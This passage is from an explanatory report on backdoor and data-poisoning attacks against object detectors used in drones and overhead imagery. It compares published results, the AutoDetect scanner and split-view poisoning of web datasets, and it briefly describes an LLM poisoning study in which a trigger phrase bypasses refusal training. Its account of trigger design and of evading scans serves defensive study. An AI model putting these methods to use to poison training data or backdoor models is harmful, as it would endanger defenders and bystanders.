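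On COCO, BadDet succeeded about 99% of the time with each of three detectors, but the true detection rate, the share of objects with the trigger that still got a correct box, was between 45% and 76%. If the company's detector behaved like FCOS, which had the highest true detection rate, then out of 500 ambulances with an orange square, 497 would get a "truck" box and 380 would still get an "ambulance" box.

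Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how the boxes are used. A program that keeps the drone away from ambulances would still recognise 380 of them, while a program that looks for trucks would find 497. A pilot would see two names on one vehicle, which is a clue. The company could also log how often boxes with different names coincide, but a clean detector produces such boxes too when an object is hard to classify, so a high count would only be a reason to investigate.

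The 99% is also far above the 59% to 63% that Chan and colleagues reported on the same collection, probably in part because the two teams counted objects differently. Chan and colleagues counted objects of every size and attributed their lower rates on COCO to its many small objects. Dunnett and colleagues tested one object at a time and skipped those too small to carry a usable trigger. Their rule would have excluded the ambulance in the earlier example, which measured 64 by 29 pixels. The 99% therefore applies to larger objects than a drone often sees.

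The small model in the previous section could never have given an ambulance two names. It had a single score, so anything that favoured "truck" counted against "ambulance". Many detectors score each class separately. Suppose the company's detector computes

$$s_{\text{truck}} = 2T - 2A + wQ \qquad\qquad s_{\text{ambulance}} = 2A - 2T - vQ$$

and reports every class with a positive score. As before, $T$, $A$ and $Q$ stand for a truck's shape, an ambulance's shape and an orange square. With $w = 5$ and $v = 1$, an ambulance with a square scores 3 as a truck and 1 as an ambulance, so the detector reports both. The "ambulance" box goes away only if $v$ is at least 2. The attack success rate measures the effect of $w$ and says nothing about $v$.

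Training on wrong labels pushes both numbers up, but it may not push $v$ far enough. Dunnett and colleagues point out that FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping boxes to each object during training, which spreads the correction thinly. BadDet+ deals with this by changing what training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda P$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's usual loss, $P$ is a penalty that grows when the detector stays confident in a triggered object's true class, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The same penalty can make triggered objects disappear from the detector's output, because a detector treats "background" much like another class.

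| Detector, on COCO | BadDet: wrong class found | BadDet: true class still found | BadDet+: wrong class found | BadDet+: true class still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

The poisoning lowered mean average precision on clean images by about one point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. For DINO, the score fell from 50.4 to 44.7, a drop that a buyer who knew DINO's usual score might notice.

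### What an attacker can do with data alone

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the training program, which also needs a record of which objects carry the trigger. Someone who can edit only the photographs and labels in a dataset therefore can't use it. It suits a contractor who trains the model, an intruder on the training servers or the publisher of a pretrained model. A company that runs its own training code on purchased images faces only the weaker attack, which changes just the data. Such a company could also find the penalty by ordinary code review, since it is a few lines long. A company that receives a finished model has no training code to review, and light retraining on clean images often failed to disable the backdoor.

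How much weaker the data-only attack is depends on the detector. Dunnett and colleagues also tested BadDet on street photographs with traffic signs, where YOLOv5 misclassified 96.6% of triggered signs and still found the true class in only 3.1% of cases. Adding the penalty made the attack slightly less effective. DINO was similarly vulnerable, with rates of 94.1% and 5.8%, while Faster R-CNN still found the true class 85.7% of the time. The YOLOv5 result is worrying for drones, where YOLO is the most common detector family.

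Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference to how YOLOv5 and DINO match each object to a single prediction during training, which puts the whole correction on one box. YOLOv5's loss also penalises even moderate confidence in a wrong class. The explanation fits the traffic-sign results, but it doesn't account for why DINO still found the true class 58.3% of the time on COCO.

They conclude that an attacker can cause misnaming through data alone only with these two detectors and only when the poisoning rate exceeds 50%. That threshold may be too high, because their main YOLOv5 result used BadDet's default rate, which was 30% in the original paper. At either rate, the attacker would have to supply a large part of the training set.

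Earlier work had made it look easier to hide objects from a detector by poisoning the data alone. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) altered 5% of the training images so that the detector would miss objects of any class that carried the trigger. They argued that a reviewer would hardly notice the changes, since human annotators often forget a box in a crowded picture. On images full of triggers, a Faster R-CNN trained on clean data had an average precision of 55.3%, compared with 20.1% for one trained on the poisoned data.

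Dunnett and colleagues showed that average precision is a poor measure of whether an attack makes objects disappear. Luo and colleagues had shrunk the training boxes of triggered objects to zero size, and detectors trained this way tended to draw duplicate and phantom boxes near the object. These extra boxes lower the precision even when the detector still finds the object. A count of individual objects showed that the attack hid 97.9% of them from DINO but only 44.4% from Faster R-CNN and 28.7% from FCOS. An operator whose drone used either of the last two would more often see extra boxes near an object than no box at all.

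### Distance, position and angle on a computer

A drone's view of a trigger changes all the time. The width of an object in the picture is

$$w_{\text{image}} = \frac{f\,W}{d}$$

where $W$ is its real width, $d$ its distance from the camera and $f$ a constant that depends on the lens and sensor. At twice the distance, the company's ambulance shrinks from 64 pixels in length to 32, and a roof sticker a tenth as long shrinks from about six pixels to three. At five times the distance, the sticker is about one pixel wide.

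In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect a backdoor in DETR, a detector related to DINO. They trained the detector to label every object as a person when a trigger of one size appeared in one corner of the picture. At the training size, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. Success fell to about 70% when they doubled the trigger's size, and below 10% when they shrank it to a fifth. If the same relationship held outdoors, a backdoor prepared for a view from 20 metres would mostly fail from 100 metres.

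Position mattered even more. Liu and colleagues ran a BadNets-style attack with six goals, covering invented, misnamed and disappearing objects. The attack succeeded 94.4% of the time on average when the trigger was in its training position, but 20.5% when they moved it step by step across the whole picture.

Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that random positions made almost no difference to misnaming on VOC (88.3% success compared with 88.2%), but they had placed the trigger at random within the object's box during training as well as testing. The two results are consistent if a backdoor responds mainly to trigger positions like those used in training.

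In DETOUR, Liu and colleagues addressed this by photographing a mug from several angles and pasting it into the training images at varied sizes and positions. The attack's average success rate across all positions rose to 91.4%, while mean average precision on clean images fell by about two points.

Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, but their evidence for that is incomplete. The attacker controls the training and alters 30% of the images to make the detector misname objects, or 70% to make objects disappear. They added real photographs of the mug to the test images digitally, and report no test in which a camera films the mug in a scene. They tested the finished backdoor with the trigger at its standard size and at 40% larger, and average success at the larger size was 87.4%. They do not report results for much smaller triggers, although the original attack collapsed at those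 sizes and a trigger appears smaller as a drone climbs. They also note that very small triggers tend to get lost as the network reduces the picture's resolution. For misnaming, they count an image as a success if at least one object in it gets a wrong name, so an ambulance labelled as both "ambulance" and "truck" would count. They give no true detection rate.

Trigger size also matters for clean-label poisoning. Dunnett and colleagues tested Align, a 2023 attack that leaves every box and label correct but trains the detector to treat the trigger as background. With Faster R-CNN, it hid 61.8% of objects when the trigger was the same size as in training and 38.2% when the trigger's size varied with the object. Training with varied trigger sizes raised the second figure to 61.9%.

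Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, compared two ways of poisoning YOLOv5 so that it would fail to detect people. With 10% of the data altered, BadDet made the detector miss 20.4% of people. Matching the trigger to the size of each person raised this to 85.9%, and the detector still missed 57.5% when only 1% of the data was altered. Qian and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training, but matching the trigger to each person's size appears to need only altered data. They then trained the detector on deliberately disturbed versions of the trigger, which does require control of the training.

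The researchers built a three-dimensional virtual world so that they could vary one condition at a time, and placed people in it wearing a T-shirt with a face printed on it. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

| | 2 m | 7 m | 12 m | Facing the camera | Turned 30° | Turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 91.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 91.7% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
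| Backdoor with the extra training | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 100% | 75.0% | 29.2% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/24, so each is probably based on only 24 pictures. At 12 metres, the untampered detector also missed 8.3% of people, so the ordinary backdoor had hardly any effect at that distance. The extra training helped a lot with distance but much less with a steep angle.

### Real cameras

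Photographs of real objects are a harder test. Dunnett and colleagues took detectors trained on pasted triggers and gave them photographs of traffic signs with real markers attached. BadDet's success rate with YOLOv5 fell from 96.6% to 82.1%, and the true detection rate rose from 3.1% to 21.8%. When the aim was to make signs disappear, BadDet+ succeeded between 93% and 98% of the time on digital images, depending on the detector, but between 60% and 85% of the time on the photographs. Most of the effect remained in the photographs, but the digital figures clearly overstated it. Luo and colleagues also used a phone to photograph objects with a printed trigger, but show only a few examples and give no success rate.

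Qian and colleagues had their T-shirt made and recorded nine phone videos in a corridor and on a rooftop, some in rain. Their detector with the extra training missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of cases. The detector with the ordinary backdoor missed the wearer in 3% to 22% of cases, and an untampered detector did so in at most 5%.

Even 78% may not hide somebody from a drone. If the misses were spread evenly, about ten of the Drexel interceptor's 48 frames a second would still contain a box, which might be enough for its tracker to follow the wearer. In practice the misses would probably cluster, because distance and angle change gradually. The drone might lose the wearer for several seconds at close range and find her again from further away.

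The highest rates with real cameras come from an earlier experiment that altered only the training data. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) bought T-shirts with a cartoon bear online and filmed volunteers wearing them. They labelled the footage for training by drawing a box around everyone except people in the blue version, and these images made up about 3% of the training set. They then tested YOLOv3 on phone videos shot indoors, outdoors, at a car park entrance and on a busy basketball court, with people up to about ten metres away. It missed the wearer of the blue shirt in 83% to 100% of each video's frames, and 97.9% on average. It still detected people wearing the same shirt in other colours, and its performance on clean images hardly changed.

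Distance and poor light weakened the attack at first. Adding about 50 training images taken from further away or in dim conditions raised the average from 85.9% to 97.9%. Without those images, the figure for one of the basketball videos was 58.2%. The added images made up for most of the loss, and the attacker did not need to change the training program.

This result limits what one can conclude from BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues call disappearance attacks "consistently unreliable" when the attacker doesn't control training, but they tested attacks meant to hide any kind of object, with a small marker pasted on digitally. Ma and colleagues hid only people and trained on photographs of the real shirt, which covers much of the body. Their version is easier for an attacker to achieve, and it is also a plausible attack.

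The two teams do agree that altering the data alone works poorly against Faster R-CNN. The T-shirt then hid its wearer from it in only 14.3% of frames on average, and Ma and colleagues reached 94% only by interfering with the training itself. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, and it learns what background looks like from a random selection of regions without a box. The unlabelled person in the blue shirt is seldom in that selection, so the model rarely learns to ignore her.

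A reviewer would find these images harder to detect than BadDet's. If 3% of the company's photographs were altered, a random sample of ten would include at least one altered photograph only 26% of the time. Even then, the reviewer would see a person in a blue shirt with no label, which could pass for an ordinary labelling mistake.

The result may not apply to drones, mainly because of the viewing angle. In one video the volunteers walked away from the camera, which hid the bear, and the detectors found all of them. A drone overhead sees mostly heads and shoulders and would often miss a print on someone's chest. A marker on a vehicle's roof would stay in view, but none of these camera tests included one.

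## The Dutch test on military vehicles and the evidence from overhead imagery

Military drones often look for tanks and trucks. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether poisoning works on detectors of such vehicles. The team attacked two detectors with a version of BadDet, then built a scanner that searches a dataset for altered images. The attack did poorly and the scanner did well, but neither result carries over easily to a drone.

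### The attacker and the photographs

The assumed attacker can secretly add a patch to a chosen share of the training images and change the labels on those images, but does not control the training itself. Later, the attacker fixes the same patch to a vehicle or building that the defender's camera is likely to film. Liezenga and colleagues excluded attacks that add faint noise to the live picture, because armed forces guard their cameras and data closely. A printed patch needs no access to either. Anyone who looked at the altered training images would notice the patch, but the team assumes nobody checks a large open dataset image by image.

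Public collections of military images are scarce, so the team assembled its own from online sources and called it MilCivVeh. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. That is fewer than two objects per image on average, compared with about 14 in the drone benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

The team fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 detectors on MilCivVeh with up to 40% of the images altered. They used the BadDet attack that makes a detector misclassify every object in an image, so they changed every label in the altered images to "military truck". They tried nine patch widths from 10 to 50 pixels and always placed the patch in the top-left corner. The table shows the most successful width at each poisoning rate.

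| Detector | Share of training images altered | Highest attack success rate | F1 on clean images in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |

At 20% the attack hardly works, and at 40% the detector performs so badly that a test on correctly labelled images should expose it. The 39.4% in between is an outlier, since the other eight patch widths gave between 17.3% and 24.0%. Chan and colleagues reached a much higher 75.7% on VOC with the same attack on YOLOv3 at a 30% poisoning rate.

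The Dutch figures are modest, but even they may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. A marker on a tank will not stay in the top-left corner of a drone's picture, and Dunnett and colleagues criticise earlier work on detector attacks in general for testing only fixed trigger positions.

### Wrong labels or the patch?

Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and the patch rather few. Their detectors often mistook cars and tanks for military trucks in clean images too, at a rate similar to the attack success rate or even higher. The size of the patch also made no consistent difference, which is odd if the detector was responding to it. Their results contain a further hint. With YOLOv10, at both 20% and 30% poisoning, the run with the highest attack success also had the lowest F1 on clean images, as one would expect if both came from general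 confusion about trucks. (At 40% this pattern breaks down.)

It is easy to see how so many wrong labels could do this. Suppose the fictional drone company has 5,000 ambulance photographs, and 2,000 of them have an orange square and the label "truck". A model that learns to use the square can fit all 5,000 almost perfectly. A model that overlooks the square sees ambulances that are labelled "truck" 40% of the time for no apparent reason, and the best it can do is give every ambulance a 40% probability of being a truck. Its average loss on these photographs is then

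$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 0.6\ln 0.6 = 0.673$$

Training should eventually teach the model to use the square, because the loss then falls towards zero. But if the dataset is small or the training run is short, training may end before the model learns this, and until then it will misname ambulances with and without the square.

A control experiment could separate the two explanations by training a detector on the same wrong labels without any patch and measuring how often it outputs "truck". Liezenga and colleagues leave the question open. Some indirect support comes from *Poisoning object detection models for surface defect inspection* (2026), which compared altered labels with altered images in steel manufacturing. Changing the labels seriously distorted the detector's estimates of how large and critical defects were, even with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Changing the images had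 little effect, even when the attacker altered more than half of the samples in a class. The study measured damage to inspection accuracy, so it doesn't show that a trigger in particular would fail.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on detectors are "underdeveloped" in their current form. This seems right for the attack they tested, but it is too broad as a conclusion about poisoning attacks in general. Misnaming every object was the least successful of BadDet's four attacks on COCO, and the T-shirt attack by Ma and colleagues hid people from YOLOv3 with only about 3% of the images altered.

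The team also warns that clean-label attacks would be far more dangerous if somebody adapted them to detectors. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) had already introduced such an attack, Align, which Dunnett and colleagues tested. That paper criticises BadDet because an inspector can easily notice when the number of labelled objects doesn't match the number in the picture.

### How AutoDetect scans a dataset

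AutoDetect examines only the images, so a defender can run it before training and with any type of detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The team trained one on ordinary photographs from COCO. An autoencoder learns to rebuild what is common in its training images, and it tends to rebuild a patch poorly when the patch resembles nothing in them.

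The scan compares each image, resized to 320 by 320 pixels, with its rebuilt copy and records the error at every pixel. A square window, 25 pixels wide, then moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the program averages the errors inside it. At window position $S$ the average is

$$e_S = \frac{1}{625}\sum_{p \in S} r_p$$

where $r_p$ is the error at pixel $p$ and 625 is the number of pixels in the window. The image's score is the largest $e_S$ anywhere in it, so one badly rebuilt region is enough to raise suspicion.

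To set the threshold for a suspicious score, the defender runs the same procedure on images known to be clean and fits a normal distribution to all their window averages. AutoDetect flags a new image if its score lies above a chosen percentile of this distribution. The team recommends the 95th percentile or higher.

The percentile in that setting applies to single windows, but an image's score is the highest score among its 87,616 overlapping windows, so the share of clean images that AutoDetect flags is not necessarily 5%. A company would have to measure this false-alarm rate on its own clean photographs.

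A defender who doesn't know which images are clean can check a small set by hand, and for MilCivVeh the team needed only 99 clean images. Training the autoencoder on MilCivVeh brought no improvement, so a defender can reuse one trained on everyday photographs.

### Detection scores

Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on three datasets in which every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch at a random position. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that AutoDetect gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

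| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

The TRACE figures come from its developers' own paper. TRACE works differently, by checking how consistently a trained detector responds to an image against varied backgrounds, so its slightly worse result means little. PAD, which was designed to locate and remove patches, was slightly behind on the military images but did much worse on the larger and more varied collections.

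PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where software looks for scratches and dents on products. Three other methods from that field, PatchCore, CFA and EfficientAD, scored about 0.5 on COCO, and the team dropped them. Liezenga and colleagues think they scored low because a varied dataset has no standard picture to compare with, whereas factory photographs of one product all look alike, so a defect stands out.

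AutoDetect's scores depend heavily on the size of the patch. The next table gives results on COCO for three window widths.

| Window width | 10-pixel patch | 15-pixel patch | 20-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch | 40-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| 15 pixels | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 pixels | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.951 |

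With the standard 25-pixel window, patches of 10 and 15 pixels are almost invisible to the scanner because it averages the error across the window. Suppose the error is 1 on ordinary pixels and 5 on the patch. A 25-pixel patch fills the window and gives an average of 5. A 10-pixel patch covers 100 of the 625 pixels and gives an average of 1.64, which an untouched area of gravel or leaves could exceed. A smaller window helps with the 15-pixel patch, but a 10-pixel patch is hard to find at any window size.

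Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a detector well enough to matter. Their results don't settle the question. The 39.4% success rate came from a 10-pixel patch, but if the wrong labels caused most of the errors, that figure isn't evidence for or against the effectiveness of small patches.

The limit is serious for drones. The roof sticker on the fictional company's ambulance was about six pixels wide in a frame 1,280 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame to AutoDetect's 320 pixels would reduce the sticker to less than two pixels. The company could instead cut each frame into full-resolution tiles, but the sticker would still be smaller than any patch in the Dutch tests.

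AutoDetect's performance also depended on the design of the patch. It did best on a checkerboard, whose stark contrast is rare in real scenes, and worst on a picture of a banana with a white border. This suggests that an attacker could evade it even more easily with an ordinary object photographed in place, such as the printed T-shirt, because the autoencoder may rebuild it as well as anything else in the scene. Liezenga and colleagues added all their patches digitally and say it is unclear whether their results apply to physical ones. MilCivVeh also consists mostly of views from the ground, with vehicles that are large in the frame, and the team calls for bigger and more representative military datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions. They also did not train a detector on the images that remained after AutoDetect had removed the suspicious ones, which would show whether the scan prevents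 a backdoor.

### What an image scan cannot find

The attack results in the Dutch study suggest that the wrong labels caused most of the harm, but the study's scanner does not check labels. It can find these altered images only because each mislabelled one also contains a patch.

An attacker can leave the patch out of the training data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines defences against FLIP, an attack on image classifiers that changes only labels. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the dataset with an ordinary backdoor, then uses a record of that training to choose which labels to change in the real dataset. The finished model responds to the trigger although no training image contains it, so AutoDetect would have nothing to flag. A person comparing images with labels might still notice a truck labelled "deer". But in one test with 1,500 changed labels,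 1,297 were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer", so even a reviewer who knew to look for trucks labelled as deer would not find them all.

Liezenga and colleagues also expect AutoDetect to do badly on faint changes spread over a whole image, because they designed it for patches. Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, tested 20 vision models on recognising manipulated satellite images. The models could usually tell patches and AI-generated changes from authentic imagery, but most often confused authentic images with ones that had subtle pixel changes. They also did worse on variants of the manipulations that were missing from their training data. AutoDetect avoids this last problem because its autoencoder never learns what a particular patch looks like.

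### Poisoned models of satellite and aerial images

Most poisoning experiments on overhead imagery concern classifiers that name the type of scene, such as "harbour" or "forest". *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) found that the effect of a backdoor attack ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the classes and on features common in satellite images. Two defences that look for unusual neuron activity were generally ineffective. The trigger was a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, which a reviewer could easily spot.

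Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, set out to hide the trigger. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version, with the broad areas of light and colour, and a set of fine details such as edges and textures. The attacker also splits a second image, the trigger, and mixes only the coarse parts:

$$x'_{\text{coarse}} = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{coarse}} + \alpha\,t_{\text{coarse}}$$

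Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ the trigger and $\alpha$ the trigger's share, which was 0.4 in the main tests. Recombining the mixture with the original details keeps roads and roofs as sharp as before but slightly shifts the image's overall tone. For the least visible version, the trigger was an average of ten images from different classes in the same dataset.

The team altered 30% of the training images and changed their labels to the next class in the list. On AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images, the ResNet18 network then misclassified 96.2% of test images with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.7%, compared with 94.7% without poisoning. On UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs, the attack succeeded 73.3% of the time. The researchers also poisoned models that assign a class to every pixel, and these models misclassified between 85% and 90% of the pixels in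 images with the trigger.

These rates count any wrong answer as a success, and Dräger and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model fails on the same altered images. Mixing in 40% of another image's coarse content might cause some errors by itself, as the yellow square did in the BadNets experiment.

Other results from Dräger and colleagues help explain the weak attack in the Dutch study. When they mixed the trigger directly into the UCM images at 10% strength, the attack succeeded only 21.3% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell to 82.4%. At 40% strength, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time and clean accuracy was back up to 92.6%. Dräger and colleagues explain that a more visible trigger makes it easier for the model to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, so the wrong labels interfere less with what it learns about clean images. Liezenga and colleagues suspected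 this kind of confusion in their own detectors.

Dataset size may also matter. A BadNets-style pattern succeeded 42.4% of the time on UCM, which has 1,050 training images, and 92.5% of the time on AID, which has 5,000. It lowered clean accuracy by nine points on UCM and by only about one on AID. The two datasets differ in other ways, but MilCivVeh is also small, so an attacker who poisoned a larger military dataset might get a better result than the Dutch team did.

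The wavelet attack's weakness as a threat to drones is that the attacker has to edit the image file before the model processes it, because the attack changes the tone of the entire image. An attacker could conceivably do this to satellite pictures that pass through several organisations before anyone analyses them. If a drone processes its pictures on board, the attacker would need access to its computer, and Liezenga and colleagues consider that kind of access improbable. A marker painted on a roof does not require this access, but *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) cites viewing geometry and change over time as the two main difficulties for physical evasion attacks on overhead imagery. Both would also affect a physical backdoor trigger.

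### Detectors trained on views from above

There is less evidence on detectors. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* is a set of models for a contest in recognising backdoored detectors, some of them trained on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. Half of the 128 models that NIST released for training have a backdoor, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The triggers can make a detector misname, miss or invent objects, as in BadDet, or move a box to one side by the box's own size. None of the aerial models use DETR, one of the three detector types, because its training was unstable on DOTA.

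An attack designed for overhead imagery can also move the box. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks developed on everyday photographs suit such imagery poorly, partly because many of its objects are tiny. Its attack can change an object's class or shift the box in the training labels so that the detector learns to put the object in the wrong place. The shifted box takes in some of the surrounding ground, and the paper says this extra background helps the model learn the backdoor on very small objects. It reports better results than existing attacks on two public collections of overhead images, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR.

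For a drone that steers by its detections, a misplaced bounding box could be worse than a wrong class name. A consistent shift in the box would make the Drexel interceptor fly to one side of its target. The interceptor's filter would not catch a shift of one box width, as in the NIST models, because it only discards jumps of more than twice the box's diagonal.

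## How altered images reach a training set: web datasets, contractors and shared drone footage

The experiments on classifiers and detectors all begin with altered images already in the training set, but a real attacker first has to get them there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a large literature assumes attackers can do this. They found that $60 would have been enough to do it for several of the largest public image collections, without inside knowledge.

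### Datasets that list web addresses

Many of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, without the images themselves. Maintainers do this because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and republishing other people's photographs raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset runs a program that visits each address and downloads whatever is there.

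The pictures at the listed addresses can change after the list is published. Suppose one entry points to a photograph on a local newspaper's website, with the caption "ambulance outside the town hall". The newspaper closes and stops paying for its domain name. A stranger buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the stranger's picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address.

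In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The shares are minimums from the paper, and the last column is each share multiplied by the size of its list.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
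| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 610 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 232,000 |

(The paper's text gives a slightly different range, 0.02% to 0.79%, for the ten datasets in the original study.) Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

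The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the domain has changed hands. To see whether anyone was still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each list, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't edit the captions, so the team also tested whether replacing pictures was enough. They found suitable captions in LAION-400M whose pictures were hosted on domains for sale for $1,000 in total, replaced those pictures in their own copy, and trained a general image model that matches pictures with text. This targeted poisoning replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made the model misclassify a chosen picture as they wanted 60% of the time. A drone company would have little direct use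 for a dataset like this because the captions come without bounding boxes, so the company is more likely to be exposed through a pretrained model.

### The fix and its cost

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, the function they chose, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and finding another file with the same code should be infeasible. If $x$ is the picture the maintainer saw and $x'$ is the one that arrives later, the downloading program checks whether

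$$H(x') = H(x)$$

and discards the picture if the two codes differ.

After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION lists) published such hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But hashes only protect people who check them, and nearly all the download scripts in use ignored the ones FaceScrub and PubFig already had. Three large lists released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

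Requiring an exact hash match also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an altered picture that still matches. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the images it first inspected, if it can afford the storage.

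### A fixed share or a fixed number?

One thousand images is a tiny share of 408 million. A large dataset offers some protection if a successful attack requires altering a certain share of the data, but much less if it requires only a fixed number of images, because a larger collection also gives the attacker more places to insert them.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. The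 largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a drone company does. They taught an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. If the same held for photographs, the fictional company could add 90,000 clean photographs to its 10,000, cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100 altered ones would still plant the backdoor.

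There is less evidence for vision. Carlini and colleagues used a single dataset size, so we can't tell whether their figure of 1,000 images would stay the same at other sizes. In the satellite and aerial experiments by Dräger and colleagues, the simple pattern worked much better on the larger dataset, where the same 30% share meant 1,500 altered images instead of 315. This suggests that the number of altered images may matter, but the datasets differed in more than size. A proper test would keep the same altered images and add only clean ones.

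In the language-model study, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors, and the team did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

### Pretrained models

A company that never downloads a web dataset can still be affected by a poisoned one if it uses a pretrained model. The main official advice on this and most of the other routes is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, calls supply-chain weaknesses of this kind a "one-to-many risk".

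The experiments support the warning, with some qualifications. The BadNets backdoor survived the Swedish retraining in a weaker form. The BadDet attacks that make a detector report nonexistent objects or miss real ones survived retraining much better than those that make it misclassify objects. Buyers of a finished model usually don't get its training images, so they can't check them with a scanner such as AutoDetect. The agencies advise buyers to ask the developer which data and sources went into the model, and to be cautious if the developer won't give assurances about them.

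### Labelling contractors and insiders

Outside firms often draw the boxes that label objects in training images. Label Your Data, a commercial labelling company, describes annotating drone video in 2022–2023 to train a client's artillery-correction algorithm. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, labels images for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency under a contract worth up to $708 million. In June 2026 it also began to offer more than 500,000 hours of labelled and validated drone footage from Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026). Enabled Intelligence's chief executive did not tell the outlet where the footage came from. Such footage appeals to buyers because they can skip much of the labelling and validation, but those are the steps in which they would have looked at the images.

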